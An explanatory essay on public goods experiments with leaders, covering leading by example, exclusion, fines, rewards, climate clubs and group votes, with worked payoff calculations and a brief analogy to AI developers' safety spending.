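# Leaders Who Can Exclude or Punish: Evidence from Public Goods Experiments and What It Means for AI Developers

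## The public goods game and leading by example

A public good, such as clean air or a flood wall, benefits every member of a group, including those who didn't help pay for it. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the paying to others, and the group can end up with less of the good than all of its members would like. Economists study this problem in the laboratory with the public goods game, in which members of a small group decide how much real money to contribute to a common pot. Some versions add a leader. In the simplest, the leader only contributes first, in view of the others. In other versions the leader can also expel, fine or reward them. An AI developer that spends money on safety and hopes its rivals will do the same faces a similar problem, so developers have reason to learn which kinds of leader raise contributions in the laboratory, and why.

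### The game in numbers

Werner Güth and colleagues used a typical set of numbers in a 2007 experiment that many later studies copied. Four players each receive an endowment of 25 points at the start of every round and choose how many to contribute. Every contributed point pays 0.4 points to each of the four players, the contributor included. Economists call this 0.4 the marginal per capita return. A player's earnings for the round are therefore:

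earnings = 25 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four)

A player who contributes a point gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, whatever the others do. The group as a whole gets 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 for the same point, a gain of 0.6. If each player gives either everything or nothing, the possible outcomes are these:

| Players contributing all 25 | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
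|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 35 | 115 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | 130 |
| 3 | 30 | 55 | 145 |
| 4 | 40 | – | 160 |

Any player who stops contributing gains 15 points. For example, each player earns 40 when all four contribute, but one who stops while the other three continue earns 55. Contributing nothing is therefore always the best choice for a player who cares only about money, but four such players earn 25 each when they could have earned 40. This conflict exists whenever the return is below 1 and above 1 divided by the number of players (here 0.25). In theory, it remains when the game lasts several rounds. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

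Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 games with 17,940 participants. First-round contributions averaged 49% of the endowment and then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, players with 25 points would give an average of about 12 in the first round and about 7 in the tenth.

### Conditional cooperation

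The usual explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced the standard test in 2001. Each player states how much he or she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. About half of their players said they would give more as the others gave more, and about a third were free riders, who would give nothing at any level. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found a similar pattern. Conditional cooperation was the most common type, free riding was frequent, and people who gave regardless of what others did were very rare. On this account, contributions decline because conditional cooperators start out optimistic about how much others will give, then give less when they encounter free riders.

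Burton-Chellew and West think instead that many players do not understand the game at first and learn from their own earnings that contributing costs them money. As evidence, they had people put money into a "black box" without knowing that other players were involved. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds, a decline that reciprocity cannot explain. Economists have not settled the argument. Wang and colleagues reported that at most 4% of their players misunderstood the game after passing a compulsory quiz. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the players in one of the two experiments still got another comprehension question wrong.

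This dispute is a smaller problem for studies of leaders than it might seem, because experimenters compare groups with and without a leader in the same game. Confusion that is common to both cannot by itself produce a difference between them. It does make the results harder to interpret, because a confused follower may copy the leader's contribution, taking it as a hint about how to play, and that would look just like reciprocity.

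### What a first mover can change

Now suppose the experimenter picks one player at random to contribute first. The other three, the followers, see the amount and then decide simultaneously how much to contribute. This is leading by example, since the leader cannot penalise or reward anyone. The payoffs stay the same. If all the players were purely selfish, having a leader would make no difference. Followers would still lose 0.6 on every point they contributed, so they would give nothing, and the leader, foreseeing this, would give nothing either.

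Conditional cooperators are another matter. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, set out a small model in which everyone dislikes earning less than others (with strength α) and the conditional cooperators also dislike earning more (with strength β). Each player gives all or nothing. When everyone moves at once, a conditional cooperator contributes only if the share of free riders he or she expects among the others is below

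(q − 1 + β) / (α + β)

where q is the marginal per capita return. Once the leader has visibly contributed, there is one person fewer to worry about, and this threshold rises by a factor of (N − 1)/(N − 2), with N the size of the group. In a group of four that is 1.5. To put illustrative numbers on it, with q = 0.4, α = 1 and β = 0.8 a conditional cooperator tolerates 11% free riders without a leader and 17% after a leader's contribution. If the leader gives nothing, the threshold drops below zero and no follower contributes. A first mover can therefore do harm as well as good.

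Even a selfish leader can gain by leading. Contributing all 25 points lowers the leader's earnings by 15, and each follower who matches the contribution in full raises them by 10, so the leader comes out ahead if two of the three followers do so. The leader breaks even if each extra point induces every follower to add half a point.

### How much the example adds

Eisenkopf and Kölpin also assembled the best evidence on whether leading by example works. In early 2020 they searched databases, followed up references and asked for unpublished work on an economists' mailing list, and found 48 studies. They kept those that used the same kind of game as Güth and colleagues, assigned at least some leaders at random, and left groups unchanged throughout. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to lead probably differ from those who don't. Twenty studies qualified, and they obtained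 complete individual data for 14 of them. Eleven of the 14 also had groups without a leader, so the comparison between groups with and without one covers 369 groups.

Players contributed an average of 37.9% of their endowment in groups without a leader and 50.7% in groups with one. Leaders gave 59.6% and followers 47.8%. The two overall averages come from slightly different sets of studies (11 and 14), so the regressions on the 11 comparable studies are a better guide to the effect of having a leader. The estimated effect is 12.7 percentage points, or 11.0 after allowing for differences between the studies.

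Applied to the game with 25 points, the averages work out as follows:

| Player | Contribution | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a group without a leader | 9.5 | 30.7 |
| Leader | 14.9 | 30.4 |
| Follower | 12.0 | 33.4 |

This is only an illustration, since the experiments differed in endowment, return and group size, but it shows that the benefit goes to the followers. They earn almost 3 points more than they would without a leader, while the leader earns about the same either way. Eichenseer (2023) came to a similar conclusion in a separate meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*. Followers give about 79% of what the leader gives, and leaders earn less than their followers but usually no less than the average player in a leaderless game. Economists call leaders' lower earnings relative to their followers the leader's curse. Eichenseer adds that few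 people are willing to lead.

The leader's effect also depends on whether the leader stays the same and on the size of the group. Groups in which the leader changed from round to round contributed 13 to 17 points less than groups with a fixed leader. The gain from having a leader shrank by 5 or 6 points with each additional member, which implies a gain of about 11 points in a group of four and almost none in a group of six. However, few of the experiments used groups larger than four, and Eisenkopf and Kölpin call their evidence on group size limited.

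### Where the example failed

The 11 studies give 12 comparisons, because one study ran groups of three and groups of six. In four of the comparisons, groups with a leader contributed less than groups without one. In the groups of six, contributions were 5 points lower with a leader. *Leadership with Individual Rewards and Punishments* (Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann, 2018) reported a fall from 56% to 49%, and an experiment by Rivas and Sutter found a fall from 40% to 35%. The Rivas and Sutter result conflicts with an earlier experiment by Güth and colleagues, which used the same endowment, return and number of rounds but found a rise from 40% to 52%.

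In *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Gächter and Renner (2014) had 24 groups of four students play for ten rounds. Half of the groups had a leader, and players were paid for accurately guessing what others would contribute. Out of 20 tokens, members of leaderless groups gave 10.24 on average and members of groups with a leader gave 9.64, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.603).

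Followers' guesses about what the others would give help to explain why. In the first round followers had only the leader's contribution to go by, and the more the leader gave, the more they expected each other to give and the more they gave themselves. After that, they could also see what the others had given in earlier rounds. One extra token from the leader raised a follower's estimate of what the other followers would give by 0.37 tokens, while one extra token in what those followers had given the round before raised it by 0.52. A leader who started low could do little to raise contributions later, and groups that started with low contributions tended to stay low.

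The same regressions give a rough estimate of the leader's return. An extra token of expected contributions went with 0.64 to 0.92 tokens of actual contribution, depending on the specification. Multiplying through gives perhaps 0.24 to 0.34 tokens from each follower in the same round for each extra token from the leader, less than the half token the leader needs to break even. A patient leader might recover the rest in later rounds as followers responded to one another, but these leaders mostly cut their contributions over time, and cooperation declined much as it did in the groups without a leader.

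On its own, this result does not count much against the average. Gächter and Renner had twelve groups on each side, and given the variation between groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points in either direction, wide enough to include the pooled estimate of 11 to 13 points. The other experiments are similarly small, so we would expect a handful of negative results even if leading by example worked moderately well everywhere.

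Leaders tended to raise contributions more, though, where leaderless groups gave less. In the four comparisons where leaderless groups already gave more than half of their endowment, adding a leader changed the average by between −7.5 and +5 points. In seven of the eight where they gave less than half, the average rose by 7 to 31 points. Some of this must be luck, since a control group that happens to give a lot makes any leader look less effective. But a randomly chosen first mover may also add little to a group that is already cooperating.

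The pooled estimate also depends rather heavily on one experiment, by Eisenkopf and Walter, which supplied 80 of the 369 groups and found one of the largest gains. Without its data, the leader's advantage at the start of the game falls from 8 points to about 6 in the most demanding regression and is only weakly significant. The finding that contributions fall more slowly under a leader is no longer significant. Ten of the 14 studies also took place in German laboratories. Overall, the evidence seems to suggest a gain of around 10 points in small groups with a fixed leader, though the effect in any particular group is quite uncertain.

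Leading by example is harder when group members benefit unequally. Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, gave two members of each group a return of 0.4 and the other two a return of 0.8. Randomly chosen leaders of either type made no significant difference to contributions. When members could volunteer to lead, low-return volunteers did raise contributions, but followers took advantage of them, and low-return members volunteered less over time. Yu and Kocher also observe that in nearly all studies, including those where leadership did not raise average contributions, followers give more when leaders give more, so a null result doesn't mean that followers ignore the leader. But a leader who can only set an example has no way to stop followers from seeing a generous contribution and still giving less.

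Yu and Kocher conclude that leaders in such groups seem to need additional tools, and Eichenseer finds that leadership is generally more effective when combined with punishment or reward. Gürerk and colleagues report that rewards and punishments raise contributions more than leading by example does. It is still unclear what changes when the leader can also penalise, and how much of any improvement is due to the leader.

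## Theory: when a threat of exclusion or a fine makes contributing worthwhile

A leader who can only set an example leaves the followers' payoffs unchanged. A leader who can exclude or fine followers can make them lose money for withholding contributions. It is fairly easy to work out how large that loss must be to make contributing worthwhile for a player who cares only about money, but harder to say whether a leader would impose it.

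### A round outside the group

Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006) gave some leaders in the 25-point game the power to exclude a follower, in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*. *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (Rivas and Sutter, 2008) explains that after seeing every contribution, the leader may remove one follower from the group for the next round. That follower keeps the 25-point endowment but gets nothing from the pot, and rejoins the group afterwards.

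Suppose the other three members, including the leader, each give 20 points. A follower who also gives 20 earns 25 − 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 37. A follower who gives nothing earns 25 + 0.4 × 60 = 49, but only 25 in the next round if the leader excludes them. Alternating between free riding and exclusion averages (49 + 25) / 2 = 37 per round, the same as contributing 20 every round. A player who cares only about money therefore has no reason to prefer contributing, even if the leader excludes free riders every time.

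The tie holds at any contribution level, not just 20 points. If everyone else gives *c* in a group of *N* with a marginal per capita return of *q*, a member who withholds *c* gains (1 − *q*)*c*, while a member excluded for a round loses (*Nq* − 1)*c*. One certain round of exclusion therefore deters free riding only if *q* is above 2 / (*N* + 1). In a group of four, that threshold is 0.4, which is the return in this game. With the same return, exclusion would deter free riding in a group of five but not in a group of three.

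Any doubt about the leader's response favours free riding. The table shows what a follower earns per round, on average over the long run, by giving nothing whenever in the group while the others give 20. A follower who contributes steadily earns 37.

| Chance that the leader removes the free rider | Exclusion lasts one round | Exclusion lasts two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| 75% | 38.7 | 34.6 |
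| 50% | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| 25% | 44.2 | 41.0 |

The longer an exclusion lasts, the less likely it has to be to make contributing worthwhile. If it lasts two rounds, contributing is worthwhile when the chance of removal exceeds one half.

The threat of exclusion also weakens as more followers free ride, because the leader can remove only one per round and each free rider spends less time outside. If two followers give nothing while the leader and the third follower give 20, each free rider earns 41 when inside. The two take turns outside and average 33, but either would earn only 29 by giving 20 instead. If all three followers free ride and the leader still gives 20, each spends one round in three outside and averages about 30, while a follower who switched alone would earn 21.

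The threat of exclusion also has no force in the last round, when there is no next round to miss. If all players care only about money, they give nothing in the last round, so a member earns 25 whether inside the group or outside it. Being excluded in the second-to-last round therefore costs a member nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rivas and Sutter therefore predict zero contributions when the leader can exclude members too, and predict that the leader will be indifferent about using this power.

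Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, nevertheless show that expulsion can promote cooperation over a finite number of rounds. This can happen when membership is worth something even if nobody contributes. If membership brings 15 points a round from some other source, members still contribute nothing in the last round, but each earns 40 points while an outcast earns 25. In the round before, a free rider gains 12 points but loses 15 in the next by being excluded, so contributing is worthwhile. A leader who could withhold the current round's benefit would have no last-round problem, because a free rider would earn 25 points instead of 49.

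### Removing the lowest contributor

A leader who can remove only one follower can still threaten all of them by always removing whoever gave least. Suppose the leader gives 20 and the followers give 10, 15 and 20. The follower who gave 10 can avoid being the lowest contributor by giving 16, which means giving up 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 points. The leader then removes the follower who gave 15, and the follower who raised their contribution earns 31.4 points in the next round instead of 25 outside the group. Giving up 3.6 points to gain 6.4 is worthwhile. But the follower who gave 15 can reason the same way and give 17, losing only 1.2 points. As followers respond to each other, the contribution each has to beat keeps rising, potentially up to the full endowment.

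When everyone gives the full 25, the incentive to contribute depends on how the leader handles ties. If the leader removes nobody, a follower earns 40 + 40 = 80 over two rounds, the same as from free riding and then sitting out (55 + 25). If the leader has to remove someone regardless, one of the three followers goes at random, and a full contributor can expect only about 68, which makes free riding clearly better. A leader who uses this rule should therefore stop removing people once no follower lags behind the others.

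In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) studied exclusion of the lowest contributor in three team production settings. They found, in theory and in the laboratory, that exclusion raises contributions, particularly where the team's output depends on average or maximum effort.

Competition over rank can also raise contributions without expelling anyone. In *Rank-Order Competition in the Voluntary Provision of Impure Public Goods*, Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servátka gave high contributors larger shares of the public good than low contributors. The median contribution was the full endowment throughout the game. When the researchers assigned ranks at random instead, contributions were significantly lower and declined over time, so the competition raised contributions, not the unequal shares. The size of the prize also matters, but Ono and colleagues (2026) found in *Rank-Based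 Incentives in Team Production* that contributions do not rise in proportion to it.

### Fines

A fine directly reduces a follower's earnings. In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, the leader receives 20 extra points each round and can keep them or spend them on fines. Each point spent takes 3 points from a follower.

In the 25-point game, a follower who gives nothing instead of 20 gains 12. If the leader spends four points on fining that follower, the follower loses 3 × 4 = 12, which cancels the gain. With a fifth point, the follower is worse off than if they had contributed. The gain from withholding 20 points is always 12, so four points are enough to cancel it whatever the other followers do. If all three followers give nothing, the leader can cancel the gain for each of them with 12 points, which is within the budget of 20. Free riders therefore don't protect each other from fines,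 as they can from exclusion. A fine also takes effect in the same round, even if that round is the last.

However, the leader has to pay 4 points to impose the fine. If the follower then gives 20 more points, the leader earns an extra 0.4 × 20 = 8, a net gain of 4. The leader breaks even if the follower gives 10 more. The fine costs the group 16 points, 4 from the leader and 12 from the follower, while the follower's extra 20 points add a net 12 each round, so the group needs two rounds of higher contributions to come out ahead.

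In the last round, a leader cannot recover the cost of a fine through later contributions, so a leader who cares only about money will not fine anyone. Followers who foresee this will ignore the threat, and as before, the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Gürerk and colleagues derive the same prediction for their experiment, that purely selfish players will neither fine nor contribute.

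### Which threat would a leader carry out?

A threat to exclude looks more credible than a threat to fine, because removing a free rider costs the leader nothing. If three members, including the leader, each give 20, the leader earns 25 − 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 29 whether or not the free rider is present. Imposing a fine always costs the leader something, and the benefit, if there is one, comes later.

However, removing a follower costs the leader nothing only if that follower would have kept giving nothing. Removing someone who would have given 10 in the next round costs the leader 4, as much as the fine, and removing someone who would have given 20 costs 8. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen make the general point that when members would rather not shrink the group, expulsion hurts them as well as the person expelled. A leader might reasonably hesitate to remove a follower who has given too little only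 once, and a follower who expects this can risk doing so.

Even when removing a follower costs nothing, a selfish leader gains from it only if the follower returns and contributes more, or if other followers heed the warning. Otherwise the leader is indifferent, and whether they carry out the threat depends on what else they care about.

### What fairness adds

Rivas and Sutter report that groups whose leader had exclusion power gave about 80% of their endowment, twice as much as groups without a leader. A calculation that leaves a selfish player indifferent at best cannot explain this result alone. Economists usually add inequality aversion, the dislike of earning less (α) or more (β) than others.

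A follower who free rides earns 49 while each of the others earns 29. Being 20 points ahead feels like a loss of 20β, which reduces the gain from free riding from 12 to 12 − 20β. If β is above 0.6, the follower contributes without any threat. If β is 0.3, the remaining gain is 6, and one round of exclusion deters free riding if its probability is above about one half. The threat no longer has to be certain, which is probably why a leader with fairly weak power can have a large effect.

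Inequality aversion gives the leader a much stronger reason to exclude than to fine. Exclusion costs the leader nothing and moves the free rider from 20 points ahead of the leader to 4 points behind, so even mild envy will normally be enough to motivate it. With a fine at a ratio of 1 to 3, each point the leader spends reduces the free rider's lead by 2, but it also puts the leader 1 point further behind each of the two followers who contributed. The standard model averages these gaps, so the changes cancel and the leader is left a point poorer. Inequality aversion alone would therefore never lead a lone leader in a group of four to fine at this ratio. The 20 extra points in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues do not change this, since they put the leader level with the free rider from the start.

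Gürerk and colleagues cite models of this kind to explain why people pay to punish. The explanation fits peer punishment better, because contributors can share the cost and need not end up earning less than each other. A leader who fines alone needs another motive. One possibility is the hope of larger contributions later. Another is reciprocity, a wish to hurt someone who has behaved badly, whatever it does to the distribution of earnings. A leader motivated by reciprocity may fine even in the last round.

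Threats can also affect what conditional cooperators believe about the rest of the group, since they can expect fewer free riders if the leader removes them. But Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2014), in *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group*, point out that selfish members who fear exclusion imitate conditional cooperators, so nobody learns how many conditional cooperators there are. In their model, the group plays a small public goods game, decides whether to exclude someone, and then plays a larger game with no further penalty. Conditional cooperators contribute a lot in the larger game only if they trust the others, and under some conditions the group does better by committing not to exclude anyone.

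The experiment tested this with 15 repetitions of the two games, forming new groups each time. Some groups could exclude a specific member. Others saw the contributions but not who had made them, so they could only exclude at random. Groups that could target exclusion contributed more in the first game and significantly less in the second. A leader whose power will end, or may fail in a crisis, should not assume that the cooperation it produced will last.

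### Excludability

The calculations for exclusion assume that the leader can stop an excluded member from sharing in the pot. Economists call a benefit excludable if someone can withhold it from people who do not contribute. A pure public good is not excludable, so a laboratory game in which the leader can exclude members strictly involves what is often called a club good.

The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If an outcast still received the full benefit of the others' 60 points, exclusion would be a reward, because the outcast would earn 49 points instead of 37 with no obligation to contribute. If the group withheld half the benefit, the outcast would earn 25 + 12 = 37, the same as a contributor. In this game, exclusion hurts only when the group withholds more than half the benefit, and a single round of exclusion comes close to deterring free riding only when the group withholds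 nearly all of it.

Many important benefits fail this test. A country that leaves a climate treaty still enjoys the cooler climate, and a developer outside an AI safety coalition still benefits if the coalition prevents an accident.

### Climate clubs

Members who can't withhold the benefit itself may be able to withhold something else. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) sets out the standard version of this remedy. A country acting only in its own interest will price carbon according to its share of the world's climate damage. With ten equal countries, each would set its price at 10% of the efficient level. With countries of their actual sizes, the average is about 12%. Treaties without penalties do only slightly better. In Nordhaus's simple model of identical countries, no coalition larger than three is stable, because each new member raises the carbon price the coalition should charge, which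 increases the gain from leaving.

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He calls the tariff an external penalty, since it comes from trade and not from the climate problem. His example has the United States deciding whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries, with a carbon price of $25 a ton:

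| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The figures are in billions of dollars a year. Part of the gain comes from the tariffs that the United States would collect from outsiders. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, provided the other side does not respond. This makes the threat of a tariff more credible than the leader's threat to fine or exclude in the public goods game, because a fine costs the leader money and removing a free rider at best costs nothing.

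Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2% or more were enough for full participation, and at $50 a tariff of 5% achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100 the club largely failed because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price but the tariff's cost to an outsider does not, so a fixed penalty that secures a moderate contribution can fail to secure a large one.

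The main objection is that outsiders could retaliate with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus assumes that countries would first amend trade law to forbid this. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because a country refrains from imposing tariffs only if it expects others to retaliate. In their model, once outsiders can retaliate, either the club does not help at all, or joining is worthwhile only if more than half of the other countries join. In the second case, it is stable for every country to join and also for none to join.

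They tested the more hopeful case with groups of five students. In one version, if all four others joined, a player earned 14 by joining and 13 by staying out. If only three others joined, the player earned 11 by joining and 12 by staying out. When a single vote could commit the group to this game, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half cooperated. When it took four votes, and those who voted for the club had to contribute, three-quarters of the groups tried it and cooperated. The order of events seems to matter, because a club that takes effect only once enough members have signed protects the early ones from having to contribute alone.

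Hagen and Schneider (2021) also allow for retaliation. They find that trade sanctions weaken the incentive to belong to a coalition until it reaches a threshold size, above which they strengthen it. Even a successful club can reduce global welfare by distorting trade. Hagen and Schneider estimate that the sanctions cannot succeed unless both Europe and the United States take part.

The most detailed model is more favourable to Nordhaus. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, let outsiders retaliate with tariffs, but assume that a core group commits first and the other countries then decide whether to join. They look for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. With the European Union and the United States as the core, that price is $53 a ton, and global emissions fall by 18.6%. Adding China raises the price to $89 and the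 reduction to 28%, about two-thirds of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. With the European Union alone as the core, the club achieves only about a third. So retaliation does not rule out a climate club, but it makes the result depend heavily on the founders' share of world trade.

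## Laboratory experiments with leaders who can exclude

Güth and colleagues found in an experiment that players contribute far more when their leader can remove them from the group. In theory, players who care only about money contribute nothing whether or not the leader has this power. Most of what economists know about leaders who can exclude comes from this experiment and follow-ups by the same researchers.

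### The design

Students at the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena, Germany, played the 25-point game in groups of four that stayed together throughout. In some groups everyone contributed at the same time, while in others a leader contributed first. Some of these leaders could also exclude other members. The researchers also varied whether one person stayed leader or the role rotated.

Rivas and Sutter later reused the data from two of these treatments, one without a leader and one with a fixed leader who could exclude followers, and printed the instructions. The experimenters picked the leader at random for the first 16 rounds. After each round, the leader could exclude at most one follower from the next round.

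The instructions used neutral terms, such as "early contributor" for the leader and "project" for the public good, and did not suggest whom to exclude or why. Players knew each other only as numbers from 1 to 4 and could not talk. The stakes were modest. The experimenters paid for six randomly drawn rounds out of 24, at 6 cents a point, and players in Rivas and Sutter's six treatments earned about 14 euros on average.

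For the last eight rounds, each group voted on whether to have a leader, once before round 17 and again before round 21. Each vote covered the next four rounds.

### Contributions

Rivas and Sutter added a treatment in which a fixed leader could reward a follower instead of excluding one. They report the averages in three of the four rows below. The average for a fixed leader without any power comes from Eisenkopf and Kölpin, who had the original data from Güth and colleagues.

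| Type of group | Number of groups | Average contribution, rounds 1–16 | Share of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 14 | 10.0 | 40% |
| Leader without power | 14 | 13.1 | 52% |
| Leader who can reward | 19 | 14.2 | 57% |
| Leader who can exclude | 14 | 20.8 | 83% |

Groups with a leader who could exclude members gave 10.7 points more than groups with no leader. Having a leader without power accounts for about 3 of those points, and the power to exclude accounts for the other 7.7, a little over 70%.

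The first of these steps is quite uncertain. Groups within the same treatment differed a lot, and with 14 groups on each side, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 5 points in either direction. Alone, this comparison is weak evidence that leading by example works, although it agrees with the pooled results from other laboratories. The evidence for the second step is much stronger. Rivas and Sutter's figures imply a margin of error of at most 6 points on the 7.7-point difference, so the effect of exclusion power is hard to attribute to chance differences between groups, though its size could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 points.

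Over the 16 rounds, contributions fell steadily in the groups without a leader and in the groups whose leader could reward, but stayed high throughout in the groups whose leader could exclude.

Followers also matched their leader more closely when the leader could exclude. Leaders without power gave 15.3 points on average and their followers 12.4. After allowing for other influences, Rivas and Sutter estimated that leaders who could reward gave about 3 points more than their followers. For leaders who could exclude, the estimated gap was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

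Leaders earned more when they could exclude. At the average contributions, a member of a group without a leader earned about 31 points a round. A leader without power also earned about 31, while the followers earned nearly 34. In groups with an excluding leader, everyone earned roughly 36, even after allowing for the rounds in which someone sat out. Compared with having no leader, a leader who could only set an example raised the followers' earnings but not their own, while a leader who could exclude gained about as much as the followers did.

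### Rotating leaders, volunteers and leaders who go last

Güth and colleagues found no significant difference between fixed and rotating leaders in their Jena experiment. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimate that groups with changing leaders contribute less seems to conflict with this, but it rests on other studies, because they included only the fixed-leader groups from Jena. Those studies differ in more than whether the leader changes. The Jena experiment compares fixed and rotating leaders within one laboratory, with fewer other differences, but its groups varied so much that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

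How the leader gets the role seems to matter more. In another of Rivas and Sutter's (2011) treatments, any member could become the leader for a round by contributing first. If nobody did so within 60 seconds, everyone contributed simultaneously. These leaders had no power over the others, but their groups gave 15.7 points on average, more than groups with an appointed leader who could reward. Rivas and Sutter then imposed each group's exact sequence of volunteers on a new group. If member 3 had volunteered in round 5, for instance, member 3 of the new group had to go first in round 5. Contributions in these new groups averaged only 8.7 points, slightly below the level without any leader.

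Someone volunteered to lead in 97% of the rounds before the first vote, and 11 of the 17 groups had a volunteer in every round. This is compatible with Eichenseer's finding that few people are willing to lead, since a group of four needs only one volunteer.

Rivas and Sutter also tried a leader who contributed last, after seeing what the other three had given. Contributions averaged 10.9 points, about the same as without a leader. So contributing in sequence does not help unless the others see the leader's contribution before they decide.

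Contributions were still 5 points higher under an appointed leader who could exclude than under a volunteer who could not. None of these treatments gave a volunteer the power to exclude, so it is unclear whether doing so would have raised contributions further. Contributions had little room to rise above 20.8 points, however.

### Whom the leaders removed

Leaders did not exclude followers very often. The number of missing observations in Rivas and Sutter's regressions implies that the 14 leaders removed a follower 27 times in total before the first vote, or about twice each in 15 opportunities.

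Leaders mostly excluded followers who had given little. The further a follower's contribution fell below the leader's, the more likely the leader was to exclude them. For a typical follower, the chance of exclusion rose by about 0.4 percentage points for each point of shortfall, compared with an average chance of about 4% in any round. Falling short of the other followers had no separate statistical effect, but followers' contributions moved so closely with the leader's that the two kinds of shortfall are difficult to tell apart. Leaders were as ready to exclude in later rounds as in earlier ones.

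Leaders did not always exclude even blatant free riders. Rivas and Sutter grouped followers by how far their contributions were from the average of the other two, and leaders excluded at most about 70% of the followers in any category. At those odds, free riding pays slightly better than contributing, so a follower who knew the odds and cared only about money would have contributed nothing. Yet contributions stayed above 80% of the endowment. Followers may have overestimated the risk of exclusion, disliked being excluded for reasons other than money, or been willing to contribute all along if the others did too. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

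Rivas and Sutter report that members returning from exclusion contributed 2 points more than expected, a result significant only at the 10% level. This estimate does not really show that exclusion led members to contribute more, because the expected contribution was based on the group's total in the previous round, which is automatically lower when one member is missing. If the remaining three give 20 each, the missing 20 points reduce the prediction by about 4 points. A returning member who gave the same as everyone else would therefore appear to be 4 points above expectations, so an estimate of 2 points suggests that returning members gave somewhat less than their groupmates.

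They may still have given more than they did before, because leaders tended to exclude people who were already contributing little. Checking this would require comparing each person's contributions before and after exclusion, which this regression does not do.

### Why rewards did less

The reward was worth 10 points to the follower who received it. The leader and the two followers who missed out each paid 2 points towards it. Rivas and Sutter made the others pay for the reward because an exclusion also hurts the remaining members, who lose a potential contributor.

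The threat of exclusion gives a follower more reason to contribute than the chance of a reward does, though each involves a difference of 12 points. A follower who wins the reward ends up 12 points better off than one who pays for someone else's. When the others give 20 each, a contributor who misses a round also loses 12 points, earning 25 instead of 37. But the leader can reward only one follower per round. If all three followers give 20 and the leader picks one at random, each has a one-in-three chance of the reward. A follower who free rides gives up that chance, which is worth only 4 points on average, and gains 12 by keeping the money. The threat of exclusion puts all 12 points at risk for any follower who considers being the only free rider.

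A leader who relies on rewards also has to pay 2 points for each one, while a threat of exclusion that works costs the leader nothing because there is nobody to exclude. As the game went on, the chance that a given follower received a reward fell by about 0.4 percentage points a round. Rivas and Sutter suggest that this decline is one reason why contributions did not reach the level in the exclusion groups. Falling contributions could also partly explain the decline in rewards, since they leave leaders with less to reward.

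Followers who received a reward gave 4.4 points more in the next round than would otherwise be expected, over twice the estimate for exclusion. But leaders rewarded high contributors, who would probably have given more than average in the next round anyway, and the regression does not account for each person's earlier contributions. The estimates therefore do not show that a reward changes behaviour more than an exclusion does.

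Overall, contributions were only about 1 point higher when the leader could reward than when the leader had no power, a difference that Rivas and Sutter describe as not significant.

### The votes

Before rounds 17 and 21, the group voted on whether to have a leader, and all four members, including the leader, had to agree. If anyone voted against, the members contributed simultaneously for the next four rounds and nobody could exclude or reward others. In the volunteer treatment, members voted on whether to keep allowing volunteers.

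| Type of leader | Groups | Voted for a leader before round 17 | Voted for a leader before round 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can exclude | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| Volunteers to go first | 17 | 7 (41%) | 10 (59%) |
| Can reward | 19 | 5 (26%) | 9 (47%) |
| Goes last | 18 | 2 (11%) | 3 (17%) |

Güth and colleagues conclude that only a minority of groups managed to install a leader, although groups with leaders did much better. Groups with a fixed excluding leader were more willing to have one, at least when each of the two votes is considered separately. Of these 14 groups, six kept the leader both times, five once and three never.

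These figures probably understate support for leaders, because a group kept its leader only if the vote was unanimous. If members voted independently and each had an 87% chance of voting yes, all four would agree only 57% of the time. With the same level of support, a rule requiring three votes out of four would have kept the leader in about 91% of groups. Members of the same group probably voted somewhat alike because they had shared the same experiences, so true support was likely somewhat below 87%. Even so, most individuals in the groups that lost their leader may well have wanted to keep one.

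The groups that refused a leader were mainly those that had done badly. In the exclusion treatment, the three groups that voted no both times had the lowest contributions in the first 16 rounds. Rivas and Sutter also analyzed individual votes from the exclusion and reward treatments together. A person was about 1.6 percentage points more likely to vote for a leader for each extra point the other members had contributed on average. Neither a person's own contributions nor having been the leader made a significant difference.

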